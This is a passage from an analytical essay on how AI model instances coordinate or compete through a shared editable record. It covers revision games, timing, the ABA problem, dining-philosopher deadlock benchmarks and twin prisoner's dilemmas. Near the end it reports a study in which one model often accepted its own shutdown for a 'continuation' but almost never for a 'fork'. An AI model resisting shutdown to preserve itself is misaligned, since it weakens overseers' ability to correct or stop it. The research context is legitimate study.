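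If a lone defector got 3.5, retaliation would stay worthwhile for longer than exploitation, so both instances would write "cooperate" immediately and never change it. With the other payoffs unchanged, gradual commitment produces cooperation if a lone defector gets less than 4.

For two players, Caruana and Einav prove that the exact order and timing of moves almost never matter, provided both have enough opportunities to revise. This would largely remove the race. One exception is a perfectly symmetric Battle of the Sexes, in which both players simultaneously lose the ability to change their minds. Two instances with mirror-image payoffs and equal editing costs are in this position, so timing could still decide which of them gets its preferred outcome. A small difference in their payoffs would decide the outcome instead. With three or more players, the result fails in general, because it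 can matter who gets to move next.

A late edit can be part of a player's original plan rather than a broken promise. In another of Caruana and Einav's examples, player 1 has an option that is better for it whatever player 2 does, but player 2's response to that option would leave player 1 with a payoff of only 1. Player 1 therefore starts with its worse option as a threat and switches once changing would cost player 2 more than it would gain. Player 1 then receives 13, or 6 after subtracting its switching cost of 7.

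Gradual commitment has some experimental support in games where players want to coordinate. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) studied a game in which the lowest effort in a group limits everyone's result. Players announced their plans and became bound to them little by little. They did better this way than with several kinds of nonbinding communication.

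### Free editing until a deadline

Suppose instead that edits are free and that a program pays out according to the entries at 12:10:00. Each instance needs 30 seconds to read the record, think and write:

| Time | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | writes "cooperate" | |
| 12:05:00 | | reads A's entry, writes "cooperate" |
| 12:09:20 | reads both entries, starts thinking | |
| 12:09:25 | | reads both entries, starts thinking |
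| 12:09:50 | changes its entry to "defect" | |
| 12:09:55 | | changes its entry to "defect" |
| 12:10:00 | gets 1 | gets 1 |

Neither instance saw the other's last edit before making its own. Even if B had opened the record at 12:09:51, it would have had no time to think and respond. The final choices are therefore simultaneous, although each instance had read the other's earlier entry. A faster tool call shortens the final period in which edits go unseen but doesn't remove it.

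The earlier entries are now cheap talk, because either instance could change them without penalty. This does little harm in the stag hunt, because if both entries are "stag", an instance that switches to "hare" gets 3 instead of 4. But in the prisoner's dilemma, if both entries are "cooperate", each instance has a reason to switch to "defect".

A designer who wants a leader and a follower can close the entries at different times. If A's entry closes at 12:09:00 and B's at 12:10:00, B has a minute to read A's final choice and respond. A's entry becomes an observed move only at 12:09:00, because A can edit it until then.

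### Revision games

Cooperation can survive a deadline even when edits carry no penalty. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) studies players who prepare actions and can revise them only at random moments. They see each other's prepared actions, and only the actions in place at the deadline count. A player who defects early therefore risks retaliation if both get another chance to revise.

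Kamada and Kandori (2019), in *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications*, give an example in which two players choose how much to give each other. A gift of size *a* is worth *a* to the receiver and costs the giver *a*². They do best if both give 0.5, but each would save money by giving nothing. Suppose that chances to revise come once a minute on average, and that both players can revise whenever one comes. The best plan that selfish players can sustain works as follows:

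1. With more than a minute left, each prepares to give 0.5.
2. In the last minute, each reduces its gift in proportion to the time left at every revision. With 30 seconds left, for example, it prepares to give 0.25.
3. If either departs from the plan, both prepare to give nothing from then on.

Under this plan, the players get 74% of what full cooperation would give them. The gifts shrink because retaliation becomes a weaker threat as another chance to revise becomes less likely. But the temptation to withhold a gift shrinks even faster, since halving a gift cuts the giver's loss to a quarter.

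If the giver's loss rises in direct proportion to the gift, cooperation is impossible, because the temptation to defect no longer shrinks faster than the benefit. A similar problem arises when players have only two moves, "cooperate" and "defect". Very near the deadline, another revision is too unlikely to deter defection. Just before that point, players who know they will soon defect have no later cooperation to lose, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier moment back to the start. A shared record with a known deadline might therefore sustain cooperation if the instances choose how much computing time to lend each other, but not if they play the prisoner's dilemma used here.

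This changes when the players don't know the deadline. In the same paper, Kamada and Kandori describe two samurai guarding a village that bandits will attack once, on an unknown night. Each evening, each samurai sees whether the other has come to the gate or is hiding. Although they fight only once, the game has the same structure as an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, so each can keep coming to the gate as long as the other does.

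For the shared file, suppose that both instances see the current entries in every round and can change them, after which the program pays out with probability *p*. If both keep cooperating, each eventually gets 3. An instance that defects gets 5 if the program pays out in that round. Otherwise the other defects from then on, and both get 1. Defecting is therefore worth

5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*.

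Cooperation can last if *p* is at most 1/2, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average. It is not guaranteed, because two instances that always defect also have no reason to change.

Economists have also tested how revisions affect people's choices. In Roy (2023), *Fostering collusion through action revision in duopolies*, players acted as competing companies and chose how much to produce. An earlier version of the study, *Action revision, information and collusion in an experimental duopoly market*, reports that when players could revise continuously until a fixed end, they settled on the quantities that theory predicts for a simultaneous game if they couldn't see each other's plans, and competed even harder if they could. Collusion was much more frequent when chances to revise came at random. *Revision Games Part I* (Kamada and Kandori, 2018) calculates that random revisions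 in this kind of competition could in theory secure 97% of the profit from full collusion.

Seeing the other player's plan therefore did not help when players could revise continuously until the end. This suggests that designers may do better to open a shared record for changes at unpredictable moments than to leave it open until a fixed time.

### An entry that changes and changes back

An editable record can also hide the fact that anything happened. This is the ABA problem, which deleted task claims can also cause. Suppose entries only report moves, and the store gives each new state of the record a version number:

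| Time | Event | Record | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Instance B reads the record and starts thinking | empty | 0 |
| 12:00:05 | Instance A defects and writes its entry | "A defects" | 1 |
| 12:00:15 | Instance A erases its entry | empty | 2 |
| 12:00:30 | Instance B tries to write "B cooperates" | | |

If the store compares contents, it finds the record empty, as B expected, and accepts the entry. B believes it is the leader and hopes A will copy its move, although A has already defected. If the store compares version numbers, it finds 2 instead of 0 and rejects the entry. B then knows that somebody has written in the record, but would need a log to find out what they wrote.

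The store has to assign the numbers itself and must not restart them at 0 when an instance deletes the file and creates a new one. Otherwise A could erase the evidence along with its entry.

The harm from erasing an entry depends on whether the entry is the move itself or only a record of it. If the program calculates payoffs only from the final record, A's erased "defect" doesn't affect them, and B is right that no move currently stands. If A defected through a payment tool, erasing the entry doesn't undo the payment.

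Version numbers also help a follower. B can send "cooperate, if A's entry is still version 1", and the store will reject this if A has changed the entry since B read it. But A could still edit the entry just after the store accepts B's reply. To prevent this, the store has to accept B's reply and freeze A's entry in one atomic operation. If the entry is the move, B can then rely on the move it observed, even though A could have changed it until then.

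### Twins with the power to edit

If B is A's twin, B can get further evidence about whether A will keep its entry by asking what it would do in A's place. B should ask whether it would leave a "cooperate" entry alone after seeing the other instance cooperate, rather than whether it would write that entry sincerely.

Evidential reasoning doesn't help A resist the temptation to edit once B's move is final and A has read it, because editing gives A 5 and keeping its word gives it 3. A twin that would edit in this position should expect A to do the same. It can trust the entry only if the model tends to keep its word even when it would gain more by breaking it.

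Suppose B estimates from its own inclinations that A will keep its entry with probability *h* if B cooperates, and will certainly retaliate if B defects. B then expects 3*h* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if *h* is above 1/3. But if A is just as likely to keep its entry after a defection, B expects 1 + 4*h* from defecting, which is always more than 3*h*. B therefore needs to know both whether A would keep its entry if B cooperates and whether A would retaliate if B defects. Experiments are needed to determine how often models act as they announced, and an instance's prediction about itself may be wrong.

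Evidential reasoning has more force when both twins can edit until the same deadline. In the last 30 seconds, both twins see that both entries say "cooperate", but neither will see the other's final choice. An instance that notices it is about to switch to "defect" has evidence that its twin is about to switch too. Without an editing fee, it should leave its entry alone if the chance that their final choices match is above 5/7, as in the ordinary simultaneous game. A fee of *k* lowers this threshold to (5 − *k*)/7. A fee of 1.5 therefore lowers it to 1/2, while a causal reasoner that expects its twin to cooperate would need a fee of 2 to leave its entry alone.

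Closing A's entry a minute early would remove this reason to cooperate, since B would see A's final choice before making its own. If B copies what it reads, A can then cooperate safely. But if B is an evidential reasoner that would defect after reading A's final entry, both instances may do better when neither can see the other's last edit.

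## How model instances act when they move at the same time

How much harm a race does depends on what instances choose when they can't see each other's moves. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had the same language models move both simultaneously and in turn in the dining philosophers problem, a classic problem about shared resources that the paper traces to Dijkstra's work in 1965.

### Five philosophers and five forks

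Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbors. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, and puts them down after each meal. At each step, a philosopher can pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, release what they hold, or wait. If all five pick up their left forks at once, each holds one fork and none can eat until one of them releases a fork, a situation programmers call a deadlock.

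Each philosopher is a separate instance of the same model. Its prompt gives the number of meals it has eaten, what it is holding, and whether the forks on either side are free. Its instructions are to avoid deadlock, maximize the group's meals and share them fairly, so the philosophers have no reason to exploit each other and only have to avoid all doing the same thing.

In simultaneous mode, all five philosophers choose from the same state of the table, without seeing what the others are choosing. In sequential mode, they act in a fixed order, and each sees its forks as the previous philosopher left them. If the first four have picked up their left forks, the fifth sees that its right fork is taken. It can then wait, which lets the fourth take the last free fork and eat.

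| Model | Runs in each mode | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% | 0% |

All five models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 in simultaneous mode, 11% to 47%, overlaps the interval for random choice. Still, no model had a lower deadlock rate than a program that picked its actions at random. Instances of one model facing similar prompts are likely to reach for the same fork, while random choices usually differ. This similarity causes deadlock here, although it helps twins in a prisoner's dilemma.

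The comparison between the two modes is imperfect because the paper describes sequential mode inconsistently. In one place all five philosophers act within each step, and in another only one does. Random play produced about a sixth as many meals in sequential mode as in simultaneous mode, which fits the second description. Each philosopher would then have had six actions in a 30-step run instead of 30. That is enough for all five to pick up a fork, but it leaves less time for a deadlock to develop and little time to eat. Gemini never deadlocked in sequential mode, but the table averaged fewer than two meals per run.

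In sequential mode, instances can see each other's moves, but Claude and Grok still failed, mostly because they waited too much. In Claude's deadlocked runs, 36% of actions were waits, compared with 11% in Gemini's successful runs. Most of Claude's other actions were failed attempts to pick up a fork. No philosopher ever held two forks or released the one it had. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suspect that a prompt discouraging waiting would help, but they didn't test one.

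### Why one round of messages barely helps

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to prevent the deadlocks in simultaneous mode. They did most of this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that failed most often:

| Change | Runs | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85% |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% |
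| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% |
| Instruction to predict what the neighbors will do | 20 | 5% |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before picking up a fork | 20 | 0% |
| Rule about which fork to pick up first | 20 | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10% |

A single round of messages is a set of simultaneous moves, because all five philosophers write their messages before reading the others'. If each announces that it will pick up its left fork, they discover the problem only after the discussion has ended. Each can still change its plan, but the others may change theirs in the same way at the same moment. In a second round, they can respond to each other's plans, and in a third, to those responses. Hasan and BusiReddyGari likewise suggest that one round is too short for the philosophers to settle on different roles, though they didn't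 test this explanation separately.

One round may have been even less useful than it sounds. The paper describes the messages as coming before the action, but the published prompts for this condition have the model give its message and action in the same reply. If the software worked that way, a philosopher's neighbors could read its first message only after all of them had made their first moves.

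With three rounds, philosophers did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. If each did so independently at that rate, all five would do so together in only about a quarter of steps. Still, none of the 20 runs deadlocked, probably because a deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, so one acting differently can prevent it. The philosophers had nothing to gain by misleading each other, so the 76.2% figure is little evidence of whether an instance would keep a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where breaking the promise would benefit it.

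The fork rule told even-numbered philosophers to pick up their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left, and it worked without any messages. Of all the changes tested with five philosophers, it produced the most meals, 0.73 per step. Three rounds of messages produced 0.56 and needed four to five times as many calls to the model. Assigning different roles in advance can thus replace observation when the instances want the same result. The effect of telling philosophers to predict their neighbors' actions is harder to interpret, because that instruction also advised waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab a fork at once.

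Both the protocol and the model affect whether instances coordinate. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines this, not the model's capability, and their results for Gemini show that the protocol can make a very large difference. But under the same simultaneous protocol, deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the model.

### Playing against a copy

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told 13 models that the other player was running the same model. Each instance then chose once, at the same time as the other, with no messages or shared memory. The researchers tested seven kinds of two-player game, with 12 to 30 trials of each version, and changed the order of the options so that instances couldn't coordinate by always picking the first one.

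Each result's score depends on the players' combined payoff. A score of 0 matches the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best possible joint result, and −1 is the worst. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shared file, a score of 0.5 would mean an average payoff of 2 per player, halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best possible result in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna did so less often, and scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. Most of the 11 smaller open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. Many instances therefore cooperated to some extent with a copy whose move they couldn't see.

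The smaller models did much worse when the two players had to choose different actions. Several scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this, like the philosophers' deadlocks, to identical reasoning, which helps two instances match but gives them no way to decide which one should do something else. The two larger models did considerably better in these games.

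Kundu and colleagues told each model that the other agent's decision-making was similar to its own by a stated percentage, which they varied from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level. Each player received 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 3 and the cooperator 0.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten decisions, but never at 100%. The older GPT-4o both cooperated and defected at every level.

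For an evidential reasoner, the right threshold depends on what "80% similar" means. If it means the probability that the other player makes the same move, whether that is to cooperate or defect, cooperating is better above 75% with these payoffs. Kundu and colleagues put the threshold at 50% in their theory. They assume that the other player would normally defect, and treat the percentage as the chance that it switches to cooperation along with the first player. Most of the models changed their behavior when the stated similarity was roughly between 50% and 75%. As it rose, their written reasoning became more superrational, and it rarely mentioned the players' combined welfare.

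But the models often accepted the similarity score without good reason. Three of them cooperated to some extent even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. In another test, the researchers told the models the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only two of the five models in that test treated the score as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. A developer who tells two instances that they are copies may therefore get more cooperation than their similarity justifies.

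Neither study varied whether a player could see the other's move, and Kundu and colleagues leave sequential games to future work. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) comes closer, but only one instance in its experiment makes a choice, selecting one of several packages of paid tasks for itself and another instance. For example, one package might pay the chooser 1 credit and the other instance nothing, while another pays the chooser nothing and the other instance 100 credits. An instance that runs out of credits is shut down.

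In the basic version, the model was told that the other instance wouldn't learn of its decision. In the second version, it was told that future partners would see a history of its decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more to others in the second version, while Claude Fable 5.1, which was already generous to nearly everyone, changed little. This shows that being observed can affect a model's choice. However, the observers here are later partners who might reward or punish the model, not a follower who reads its move before replying in the same game.

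The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Perrault and Wilder called the other instance either a "continuation" of the chooser or a "fork", and kept the rest of the text identical. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if a continuation would receive 10,000 credits, but almost never if a fork would. Whether an instance treats another as its twin may therefore depend on a single word in its instructions. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behavior in such situations changes easily with the framing, so the results may not carry over to other settings.

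### When people know who moved first

People sometimes behave differently when they know the order of moves, even if they can't see the moves themselves. In 1990, the economist David Kreps reported that when he had Stanford students play the Battle of the Sexes one after the other, without showing the second player the first one's choice, the first player got their preferred outcome more than 70% of the time. He described this as casual experience, not a controlled experiment. Penta and Zuazo-Garin quote his observation, and their theory offers one explanation for the behavior.

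Cooper and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 1993. According to Capra and colleagues, players who chose simultaneously mixed their choices, as theory predicts when neither player has priority. When players knew who had moved first, they tended to coordinate on the outcome that player preferred, even though the second player still couldn't see the first player's choice.

Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, looked for the same effect in larger groups. In one experiment, 45 students in groups of five each requested some amount from a common pool. If the requests added up to more than the pool contained, nobody got anything. Players knew their position in the order but not what earlier players had requested. The table compares their average requests with those from a similar experiment in which players did see the earlier requests:

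| Position | Earlier requests hidden | Earlier requests visible |
|---|---|---|
| First | 139 | 172 |
| Second | 122 | 135 |
| Third | 116 | 125 |
| Fourth | 103 | 104 |
| Fifth | 102 | 102 |

Early players asked for more than later ones in both versions, but the difference was smaller when requests were hidden. It was then statistically significant only when players were unsure how large the pool was.

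In a second experiment, 70 students decided whether to contribute to a prize that required at least four contributors out of seven. If players could see earlier decisions, the first three should refuse and leave the last four to contribute. With decisions hidden, the share of contributors rose from 15% in first position to 40% in last. But most students ignored their position. When Rapoport moved them between the early and late parts of the order, 50 of the 70 made the same choice both times in the first pair of games, and 42 did in the second.

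In the Battle of the Sexes, moving first may simply draw attention to one player's favorite outcome. In *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, Weber, Camerer and Knez therefore used a game in which everyone prefers the same outcome. Three players each choose an effort level from 1 to 7, and the lowest level chosen limits what everyone earns. When the players moved one after another without seeing earlier choices, they chose levels about one step higher on average than when they moved simultaneously. In a 1996 version of the paper, Weber and colleagues called the effects of timing weak.

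Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, offered a different explanation for this result. Weber and colleagues had kept the same groups and the same first mover throughout, and had shown players the results after each round. A first mover could therefore choose a high level in one round to show the others what to expect in the next. Li got the same result with fixed groups. When Li reshuffled the groups every round, the average level began at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2, even though players still knew who moved first.

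That reshuffled test involved only nine people, and Li reports no matching test of simultaneous play. Li's two-player stag hunt experiments are more convincing because they include both versions, with new partners in every round. Players took the safe option 79% of the time when they moved in a known order and 77% when they moved simultaneously.

Li's objection doesn't apply to Rapoport's first experiment, in which players never learned what the others had requested. It also doesn't seem to explain the results of *Order of Play, Forward Induction, and Presentation Effects in Two-Person Games* (Muller and Sadanand, 2003), in which 120 people played 1,800 one-shot games. Knowing the order of play shifted their choices toward those of players who could see earlier moves, though less so in more complex games. Timing alone therefore seems to have some effect, but it is modest and doesn't appear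 in every game.

Capra and colleagues had 108 people play two games that, like the prisoner's dilemma, have only one equilibrium. In the first, two players each claim an amount between 4 and 8. If the claims differ, the player who claimed less receives the lower claim plus 1, and the other receives the lower claim minus 1. Each player therefore wants to claim slightly less than the other, and in equilibrium both claim 4.

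In the first game, 37% of first movers claimed the minimum, compared with 15% of second movers and 26% of people who moved simultaneously. If first movers had acted as if the second player could see their claim, they should have expected to be undercut anyway and claimed 8. In the second game, which was about trust, the order made no difference. These results give little reason to expect that telling two instances who moves first would make them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. It might even make the first one more likely to defect.

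### Testing instances with a controlled race rate

None of these experiments both gives model instances a shared record and controls how often they race. *DPBench* compares only the cases where all moves are simultaneous and where none are. Khan's studies measured how often agents acted on old information, but those agents were working on shared tasks, not playing a game with conflicting payoffs.

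A researcher could control how often races occur by having software delay one instance's entry, in a chosen share of runs, until the other instance has read the file. The prompt would give both instances that share and the rule the software uses to make a follower's move. The researcher would then record what each instance does when it finds the file empty.

With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma used here, race rates of 10% and 60% would be enough to distinguish the two kinds of reasoning:

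| Instance that finds the file empty | Follower copies | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoner | cooperates at 10%, defects at 60% | defects at both |
| Evidential reasoner, certain that its twin will match | cooperates at both | defects at 10%, cooperates at 60% |

An instance that cooperates in all four cases may care about the other's payoff or may just be responding to the word "copy". One that defects in all four may have ignored the race rate. Ten decisions per case, as in Kundu and colleagues' tests, could reveal a complete switch between moves, but not a small change in how often a model cooperates. Even with no deadlocks in 20 runs, Hasan and BusiReddyGari could rule out only true deadlock rates above about 16%.
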